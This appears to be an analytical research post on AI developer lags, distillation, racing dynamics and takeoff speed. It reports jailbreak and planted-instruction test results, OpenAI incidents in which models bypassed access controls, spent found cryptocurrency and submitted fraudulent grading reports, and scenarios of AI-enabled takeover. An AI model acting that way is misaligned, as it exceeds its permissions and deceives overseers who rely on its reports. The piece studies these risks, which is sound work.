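The average Chinese lag of seven months includes a long gap at the start. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024. The average also does little to confirm the open-weight results, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and both comparisons therefore largely measure the same few companies.

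In cyber tests, the lag is longer when the tasks are longer. On 70 narrow tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's best model from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours, GLM-5.2 only got as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not at the cyber frontier when it was new.

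Small differences in reliability compound over a long task. A model that succeeds at each step 98% of the time completes 32 steps in a row 52% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes them 19% of the time. AISI treats the longer lag as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks.

In July AISI could not say whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump in cyber ability that two US models had made in April. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that by December Moonshot's open-weight model had matched Anthropic's June frontier model on three new simulated networks, although neither completed the hardest one. AISI concludes that the gap "has broadly held", so followers are improving about as fast as the leaders.

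It is hard to see a clear trend in the gap. Epoch AI's average gap rose from three months to four, but its gap in points rose from about 7 to 8 (margin of error 7 to 11). The gap AISI found in cyber fell from 6–10 months in 2025. In Raschka's figures, the lag at release fell from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 to 95 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it was 175 days for Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, released on 1 December 2026.

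### The leading US labs

The gaps between US labs matter more for the second system problem than the gap to open-weight models. If one US lab builds a safe advanced AI, the next developer to reach the same level will probably be another US lab. Epoch AI's scores allow a rough calculation of the gaps between these labs in early 2026.

| Release date | Model | Developer | Score | Days after a rival first reached that score |
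|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 | new record |
| 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 155.3 | 0 |
| 19 February | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.6 | new record |
| 5 March | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 | new record |
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Meta | 155.1 | 62 |
| 16 April | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 156.2 | 56 |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 159.4 | new record |

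Google held the record for two weeks before OpenAI took it back. Anthropic and Meta were about two months behind with their April models. Even these small differences may not be real. Epoch AI's uncertainty range is 153 to 164 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 154 to 165 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the index doesn't show which was better.

Developers are also close in cyber ability, a more dangerous skill. The two models behind April's jump were Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, after Mythos Preview.

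Followers can also overtake leaders. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in October Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on another Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic's lead over Moonshot was therefore a poor guide to how far ahead other US labs were.

### What the figures leave out

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. As Raschka points out, labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The real lag is

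public lag + time the leader held its model back − time the follower held its model back.

The 52 days between the public releases of Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro may understate how far Moonshot is behind Anthropic. Companies rarely publish how long they had a model working before releasing it. To use invented figures, if Anthropic had Fable 5.1 working for 90 days before release and Moonshot had Kimi K3.1 Pro working for 30, the real lag would be 112 days. Published lags also leave out the unreleased models that Anthropic and OpenAI used to find cryptographic weaknesses, one of the year's most worrying results.

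Developers can also tune a model to do well on particular benchmarks, especially if the questions are public. On eight private benchmarks, open-weight models in 2026 were about eight to ten months behind, compared with four to six on nine public ones. Epoch AI also thinks benchmark tuning makes its own figure too low. But the private results may overstate the gap. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and faulty hosting can make a model look worse than it is.

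Finally, benchmark scores don't show how many copies of a model a developer can run. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion. A developer with an equally good model but a tenth of the computing power can run only a tenth as many copies, if each copy needs the same hardware. This matters a great deal if the danger comes from large numbers of AIs working together.

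Followers can make up for some of this disadvantage with cheaper models. One of AISI's long cyber runs cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. If prices reflect the computing power used, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power could run about a fifth as many copies. DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $1.19 per run, but it was less capable.

### How followers keep up

*Keeping up with the GPTs* examines why companies with a tenth of the leader's computing power haven't fallen years behind. Followers make discoveries of their own, and DeepSeek in particular has found ways to train models more cheaply. But the leaders also have excellent researchers, and they can run more experiments. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect followers to innovate faster than the leaders.

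Followers also learn from the leaders' papers and former staff, and try to work out the rest from public information. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But even a company that understood a new method immediately might need three months to train a model with it, and leaders can learn from followers too. MiniMax and Zhipu still use more computing power on experiments than on training their final models, which suggests that they can't just copy a complete method.

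Lack of access to chips limits the Chinese companies more than the others. The US restricts sales of advanced chips to China and announced further limits on 16 November 2026. Chinese companies can still smuggle chips, rent them abroad through cloud services or buy less advanced Chinese ones. In April Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but was less sure about the years after that.

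Distillation helps followers more than leaders, because a weaker model has more to learn from a stronger one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an early example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. This gave them 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to improve a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

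Distillation works well until the student model becomes too small. DeepSeek-R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A model with 32 billion parameters that learned from R1's outputs scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. From this and other patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the computing power a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. With a threefold saving, a follower's tenfold disadvantage in computing power would shrink to a little over threefold.

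A follower can distil R1 from about 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of its answers, far fewer than the 100 billion that Epoch AI estimates MiniMax may have collected from Claude. But answers alone are unlikely to produce a strong reasoning model. The follower probably still has to let the model practise on problems and learn from its mistakes, which takes computing power and a good deal of engineering.

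### The dispute over distillation

In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. CyberScoop quotes the agencies' claim that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The agencies also listed which models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

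China's embassy had called a similar White House accusation in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Chinese officials were milder in private talks in July. A US official told Reuters that they defended distillation as a standard technique and were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is also legal and common outside China. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers' use of it to build competing models, and much of the dispute is therefore about broken contracts and disguised accounts.

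The US official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The public evidence fits the second view better. Records of millions of requests can show that a company collected answers, but not how much those answers improved its model. Epoch AI's estimate suggests that distillation is important but not the whole explanation. Moonshot also had little time to copy Fable 5.1, the model that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched. It made Kimi K3.1 Pro by further training Kimi K3, released in July, and introduced it only 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out. Moonshot could have used Fable 5.1's answers in the last stage of training, or an older model's answers before that, but it must already have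 had a strong model of its own.

A better test would be to cut followers off and see whether their lag grows. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, expects it would. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports his argument that the abilities of distilled models may not last as companies get better at detecting distillation. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

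### Slowing a dependent follower

A follower that needs the leader's outputs has not rediscovered the technology independently, and the leader has some power to slow it down. The leader can look for suspicious accounts, sell its best model only to customers it trusts, or keep the model to itself. Fudan University notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already coordinate against unauthorised distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

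The delay from blocking distillation might be substantial but would not be permanent. Suppose distillation lets a follower use a third of the computing power it would otherwise need, and its supply of computing power grows fourfold a year, about as fast as Anthropic's spending on it. Without distillation, the follower would need log 3 / log 4 = 0.79 years, or nine and a half months, to make up the difference. Better algorithms would shorten this delay and tighter chip controls would lengthen it. The follower could also distil from open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw.

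A leader that keeps its best model private can also run many copies of it to speed up its own research, while followers learn only from weaker models. Epoch AI described the research gains in April as perhaps noticeable, but expected them to matter much more within a few years. The gap could then grow even if everyone's share of computing power stayed the same.

None of this would do much to slow another frontier lab. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have the money and staff to train leading models without copying one another's outputs. In early 2026 they were at most about two months apart on the public scores, so the premise that a second developer will soon match the first looks strong for them. It is weaker for developers that depend on these labs for training data.

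## Whether a later system would be less safe

Other frontier labs are the developers most likely to build a second system soon, and they have safety teams of their own. The argument works even if they are as careful as the first developer, because small risks add up across many developers. The premise that a later system would be less safe becomes much stronger if competition makes developers careless.

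### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety a developer would give up to finish first. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team's capability *c* is random, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

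When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race. When µ is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by skipping precautions.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if it is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. This makes *e* the largest risk of disaster that a team would accept to avoid losing to a perfectly safe rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind, which would mean an *e* of at least 0.1.

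Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. All the teams choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives

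*s* = µ / (*en*),

or complete safety if µ is at least *en*.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the strongest team wins, and its safety depends on its lead, Δ, over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team would have to lower its own safety to *s* − Δ. Losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team, so overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. A team with a narrow lead therefore has to take large risks to keep it.

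In the third case, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams choose less safety. When µ is 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them usually raise the risk. More surprisingly, so does information about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak will probably lose anyway, so it gives up little by cutting precautions. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead.

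Extra teams can also make the race safer if each knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With µ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 2.1% for two teams but only 0.5% for five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

The race in this model ends when the first AI appears, so the results are mainly a reason to doubt that the *first* system will be safe. They also hint that a second would be less safe. With two teams, an enmity of 1, µ at 2 and each team knowing only its own capability, the winner runs an average risk of 33%, while the loser was planning to run a risk of 67%. But the loser might change its plans once the race was over. It could take its time, or it could become desperate to catch up before the leader got further ahead.

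Later models change some of these assumptions. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager let the team with the lower score win some of the time. They found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. They also found that learning how far apart they are can make a race safer if the gap is large, because teams then have room to be careful, but gives them more reason to cut corners if it is small. The leading US labs were at most about two months apart in early 2026 and could all see each other's scores, which looks like the more dangerous case.

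*To regulate or not* (2019) assumes, more hopefully, that careless developers move faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out their progress, while careful developers lose nothing. If early accidents work like this, some careless developers will drop out before they build anything very dangerous, but that doesn't help if their first serious accident harms everyone.

### The most optimistic developer decides

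Developers can also build something dangerous without any rivalry, by misjudging it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, any of whom can take an action alone. If each follows their own judgement, the action will be taken more often than is good for the group.

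Suppose five labs are each deciding whether to launch a system whose true value to the world is −1 on some scale. Each lab estimates the value with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, and launches if its estimate is above zero. A single lab would launch 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of the five would launch is 1 − 0.84^5, or 58%. If they instead averaged their estimates and all followed the result, the chance of a launch would be about 1%.

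The 58% assumes independent errors, and would be lower if the labs shared some misjudgements, as they probably do.

The reply *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that people who know they are fallible should act more cautiously. In the example, if each lab launched only when its estimate was above 1, the chance of a harmful launch would fall from 58% to 11%, and the labs would still launch a system with a true value of +1 in 97% of cases. But all five labs have to do this. If one keeps the old rule, the chance of a harmful launch rises to 23%.

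*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone more broadly. That may be right for most inventions, but good average results are not very reassuring when a single mistake could be irreversible.

The curse doesn't imply that the most optimistic lab launches second. If all five labs could launch today, the most optimistic one would go first and the more cautious ones would follow. The first system will be the safe one only if a careful developer is far enough ahead that nobody else can launch yet.

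### How safety practices differ

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest recent comparison of developers. Seven outside experts, including Trager, graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | D |
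| Meta | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | F |
| xAI | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The three highest grades went to companies at or near the frontier, which supports the idea that followers are less careful. The three failing companies are American, Chinese and French, so nationality alone doesn't explain the difference. The grades also partly measure openness. Ten of the 37 indicators concern sharing information, so a careful but secretive company would do badly. Moonshot, which makes the leading open-weight model, isn't on the list.

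According to the Future of Life Institute, the leading developers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. This is roughly what the racing model predicts for closely matched teams.

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, reported its tests of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

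CAISI is not a neutral evaluator. Its announcement quotes the US commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates". But bias alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 8% and 94%. A better objection is that these models are now old, and that the tests mostly show how easily people can misuse a model, not whether a more advanced one would turn against people by itself.

The newer *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in simulations. This test can't be used to compare its safeguards with those of the American models, because the testers had switched off some of the American safeguards to measure those models' full ability. Kimi K3 was less dangerous in one respect, because it was less capable of carrying out an attack. It completed an average of 17 steps of AISI's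 simulated 32-step attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

A former US official writing in Just Security seems to overgeneralize in claiming that American developers test their models rigorously and publish extensive documentation, while Chinese developers do neither. The Future of Life Institute praises Alibaba for disclosing more about its models' misalignment than its peers do. But none of the three Chinese companies in the institute's index has published a safety framework. Outsiders have also tested their models much less than American ones, so some of the apparent difference in safety may be due to having less evidence about the Chinese models.

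A developer's own safety practices matter less once it publishes a model's weights. Anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards, and as AISI notes, the developer can't recall it. Even if the model was safe on release, one careless owner could make it unsafe. The second system would then be a modified copy of the first, so it wouldn't require rediscovery.

### Reasons to expect improvement

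In many technologies, later versions are safer. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952, and in 1954 two Comets broke up in flight, killing 56 people. Investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue and published their findings. Boeing could use those findings in its 707, which began carrying passengers in 1958. A second AI developer could learn from the first one's accidents in the same way, if the accidents are small enough to survive and somebody notices them.

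Safety methods also spread more easily than other trade secrets, because their inventors often want rivals to use them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls his company's strategy a "race to the top". In a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he argues that showing how to build AI responsibly raises the standard for the whole industry, and that this works far better when the company doing it is at the frontier. Five companies have recently published or updated fuller safety frameworks, though approaching legal deadlines in the US and Europe may explain this as well as Anthropic's example does. If influence depends on being at the frontier, every company that cares about safety also has a reason to keep racing.

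Followers also have selfish reasons to want control over their systems. Customers won't keep paying for an agent that ignores them, and governments don't want one that embarrasses or attacks them. But this kind of control can evidently be quite narrow. CAISI found that Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K2 Thinking gave heavily censored answers in Chinese but fairly uncensored ones in English, Spanish and Arabic. Such control also doesn't protect against an owner who orders an obedient AI to do harm, which was Herd's worry.

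Commercial pressure is best at correcting failures that customers can see. Customers will notice an agent that deletes their files, but not one with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe. A company also can't lose more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to treat a global disaster as worse than its own bankruptcy.

Even so, some followers are doing more than the market demands. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights. Removing the data should be harder to undo than training the model to refuse requests, because anyone who downloads the model would have to teach it the missing material. The same month, China proposed a ban on exporting AI tools that generate malware.

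The results were mixed, but Kimi K3.1 Pro still matched Anthropic's June model in AISI's simulated attacks. Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that advance the frontier of cyber ability, but that still allows it to release models that match what the leading models can already do.

### Whether the first system is safe

The argument assumes that the first system is safe, but no frontier developer has shown that its own system is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), one of the most detailed attempts, sets out eight claims to support the company's view that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low. It argues, for example, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. Models may recognise tests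 more often than it thinks, and their behaviour may change suddenly as they grow.

Anthropic previously rated this risk "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that senior people at the company disagreed about whether to raise that rating.

Three researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the case in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, guessed that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly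 light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing.

When a model is safe because it is weak, its safety is little evidence that its developer could make a much stronger one safe. The safety margin that weakness provides may already be shrinking. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

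OpenAI has disclosed actual failures by its models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counts 19 cases by mid-October in which they acted without authorisation. One model bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, although its written reasoning contained repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. Another found a cryptocurrency wallet during a test and spent money from it. In October, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports on an evaluation.

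None of these incidents was a catastrophe, and nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many tasks the models performed. A company that publishes its failures may also be safer than one that does not. The delays in discovering them are more worrying. The model used the wallet on 26 June, but OpenAI did not find out until September, by which time a rival lab could have released an equally capable system.

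OpenAI says it has since improved its grading, blocked models from the live internet during training and testing, and extended its monitoring. Other developers may need similar fixes. Forlini reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suspects OpenAI's automated graders rewarded cheating in training when they failed to spot it. Any lab that relies on automated grading could make the same mistake.

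Researchers also can't yet tell reliably whether such fixes work. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to escape human control. Models may score well on alignment tests only because training taught them to pass. This weakens the hope that a first success would prove a shared safety technique sound. If nobody can recognise that success, a second developer who carefully copies the first one's methods may also copy a hidden flaw.

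## Equal capability and what a head start is worth

An unsafe second system can outcompete or defeat the safe first one only if the two are close in power. The value of the first developer's head start depends on how fast AI is improving, so the two months that separated the leading US labs in early 2026 could mean almost nothing or could be decisive.

### What parity means

Two systems are at parity if neither would have a better than even chance of permanently disabling the other by attacking, assuming the attacker uses the best plan available to it, the defender responds as well as it can, and each uses everything it controls. They can be at parity without being equal. The 50% threshold is arbitrary, and a desperate AI might attack at much worse odds, but the definition needs a threshold.

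Equal capability doesn't guarantee parity in this sense. If whoever strikes first usually wins, as in Bostrom's "safe first strike" world, either of two identical systems can overpower the other by striking first. Systems with unequal capabilities can still be at parity if defence is easy enough.

Benchmark scores omit much of what would decide a fight between two AI systems, including the computing power to run many copies and let each think for longer. A system with money can buy more computing power and hire people. Laboratories, factories and robots let a system act outside a computer. Legal and military access also matters, because a system with the government on its side can have its opponent's servers seized.

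Even users of the same model can have vastly different amounts of computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough guess that AI companies use their models with 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does. *Alignment is not all you need* argues that publishing a model's weights wouldn't make the world fair, because whoever had the most computing power would dominate instead of whoever built the model.

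A weaker system with more resources can match or even outperform a stronger one. Suppose the stronger system gets into a well-defended network in 60% of attempts and the weaker one in 20%, but the weaker one can make ten attempts for every one by the stronger. The chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. This works only if the attempts are independent and it is obvious which one succeeded. If the task requires an idea that the weaker system can never produce, running more copies of it will not help.

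An equally capable system with almost no resources could take years to catch up. If a thief ran a stolen copy of a frontier model on one rented server while its developer ran 100,000 copies, their benchmark scores would be identical, but the thief's copy would have to double its resources about 17 times to match what the developer already had. The developer would also be growing. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. If the developer grew at that rate and the stolen copy doubled its resources every two months, the stolen copy would need almost four years to match the developer.

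For most of that time, the stolen copy would have no chance in a direct contest, but it might still be able to design a pathogen, because that takes one good laboratory rather than 100,000 copies of the AI.

### From a time lag to a capability ratio

Suppose a single number can express capability, that this number doubles every *d* months, and that the follower passes through the same levels as the leader, *L* months later. The leader is then always

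2^(*L*/*d*)

times as capable as the follower. A four-month lag is worth a factor of 2 if capability doubles every four months, and a factor of 256 if it doubles every two weeks.

| Lag | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month | Every half month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| 7 months | 1.8 | 3.4 | 11 | 128 | 16,384 |

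These figures are only illustrations, because no existing measure gives "twice as capable" a clear meaning. METR's time horizon does double regularly. It is the length of software task, measured by how long the task takes a human, that a model completes in about half of its attempts. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, which is close to the second column of the table. But a system that can handle tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as hard to defeat.

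### Catching up

The follower may also improve faster than the leader. Let both start from the same level *K*, the leader *L* months earlier, and let them grow exponentially at constant rates *g*₁ and *g*₂. When the follower has been going for *t* months, the leader has reached *K*e^(*g*₁(*L* + *t*)) and the follower *K*e^(*g*₂*t*). These are equal when *g*₁(*L* + *t*) = *g*₂*t*, so the follower catches up after

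*t* = *g*₁*L* / (*g*₂ − *g*₁).

With a four-month lag, a follower that grows 10% faster than the leader catches up in 40 months, and one that grows 50% faster catches up in 8 months. If the leader's capability doubles every four months, it will have risen about 2,000-fold by the time the slower follower catches up, and whatever that follower might have prevented or caused will probably have happened already. The leader's capability will have risen only eightfold by the time the faster follower catches up.

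Assuming constant rates of improvement favors a follower that relies on copying. Such a follower improves quickly while it has a lot to copy and slows down as it catches up, so it may close most of the gap without ever overtaking the leader.

Safety can reduce the leader's advantage in two ways. If restrictions cut its effective capability to a fraction *s* of what it would otherwise be, the ratio becomes *s* × 2^(*L*/*d*), and the advantage disappears when

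*L* = *d* log₂(1/*s*).

Halving the leader's effective capability therefore cancels a lead of exactly one doubling time, whether that is four months or two weeks. An ongoing slowdown is worse. If safety work slows the leader's growth by a third, the follower grows 50% faster than the leader and draws level after eight months, whatever the doubling time.

AI that improves AI could also make growth faster than exponential, because each improvement would speed up the next. In one simple version, capability grows at a rate proportional to its own square. It then follows

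*K* = 1 / (*a*(*T* − *t*)),

where *a* is a constant, and becomes infinite at time *T*. Nothing real can do this, so the formula only applies until growth runs into some limit. If a follower takes the same path four months later, the leader is 1.3 times as capable a year before *T*, twice as capable four months before and five times as capable one month before.

Under these conditions, a faster follower may never catch up. Suppose the leader starts 12 months before *T*, and the follower starts four months later with a value of *a* that is 50% higher. The follower then stays at two-thirds of the leader's capability until *T*, whereas with exponential growth the same advantage closed the gap in eight months. With any smaller advantage, the follower falls further behind.

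Bottlenecks reduce the advantage of a head start. If capability rises from zero by the same amount every month, a leader with a four-month head start is only 11% ahead once the follower has worked for three years.

### Whether one project can pull away

Bostrom calls the largest possible lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning an advantage, in technology or anything else, that is large enough to achieve complete world domination. If that took a hundredfold lead in capability, the leader would need to be 6.6 doublings ahead, which is over two years if capability doubles every four months and a little over three months if it doubles every two weeks. Nobody knows how large a lead it would really take, and a developer that had the advantage might be too cautious or too decent to use it.

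In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that how much a head start matters depends on the length of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If takeoff lasts hours or days, the first project will probably complete it before the next one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together. A takeoff of months or years could go either way, because lags between competing projects are often about that long.

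The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008 and in person at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. Jane Street planned another panel on the subject for October 2026, according to Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*. Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to redesign itself could race ahead with little outside help. He pointed out that human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains, yet humans are vastly more powerful. Hanson thought that ability comes from many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, which different firms develop, sell and copy. He therefore expected one project to grow along with the rest of the economy, as a single firm did in the Industrial Revolution.

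Hanson and Yudkowsky were each partly right. Frontier AI needed an industry of chipmakers, data suppliers and competing labs, as Hanson would have expected. But that industry produced a few very general models, which is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind than to Hanson's large collection of specialised tools.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo later argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a gradual takeoff could also produce one dominant project. He reasoned that since the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year technological lead has plausibly been enough to dominate. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, the necessary lead shrinks to between 0.3 and 3 years, and leads of that size are fairly common. He was responding to the view that many projects would trade with and steal from each other, so that rivals would be only slightly weaker than the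 leader and could form coalitions against it.

Kokotajlo then found that his argument had confused leads measured in ideas with leads measured in time, as he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. If a leader has 90 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival finds 30 a year, the leader is three years ahead. If everybody starts working ten times as fast, the rival finds 300 a year, and the lead shrinks to less than four months. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows but the gap stays at three seconds. If a strong wind behind both cars provides most of the acceleration, the gap in seconds shrinks.

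But this correction may go too far. When everyone speeds up together, *L* and *d* shrink in proportion, so the leader's head start is shorter in months but the capability ratio 2^(*L*/*d*) stays the same. When a reader asked Kokotajlo whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, he replied that it might and called his model "a bit janky".

If the leader's acceleration comes from its own work and a rival has to go through the same acceleration by itself later, *L* stays at four months while *d* falls, and the leader's advantage grows enormously. Much of the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky is therefore about how much of the progress happens inside one organisation. Kokotajlo guessed that a single corporation with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a decisive strategic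 advantage.

He also thought that a corporation wouldn't have to fight the US government to win, because it could take the government over through lobbying, activism and some underhand methods, all improved by AI. If that is right, legal and military access is a poor guide to parity. A system that is persuasive enough could acquire both.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom supporters of the gradual view often cite, doubted that a company could pull this far ahead, but he accepted that a major power could do so and then win a war easily. He now thinks development could be fast. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano in November 2026 gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence that could overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows development.

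Gradual progress can still be very fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100%. A rival four months behind the leader would reach 20% with nearly all of those three years left. If the same change took three months, the leader would reach 100% before the rival reached 20%.

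### AI research done by AI

Evidence that AI speeds up AI research became much stronger during 2026. In May, Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*).

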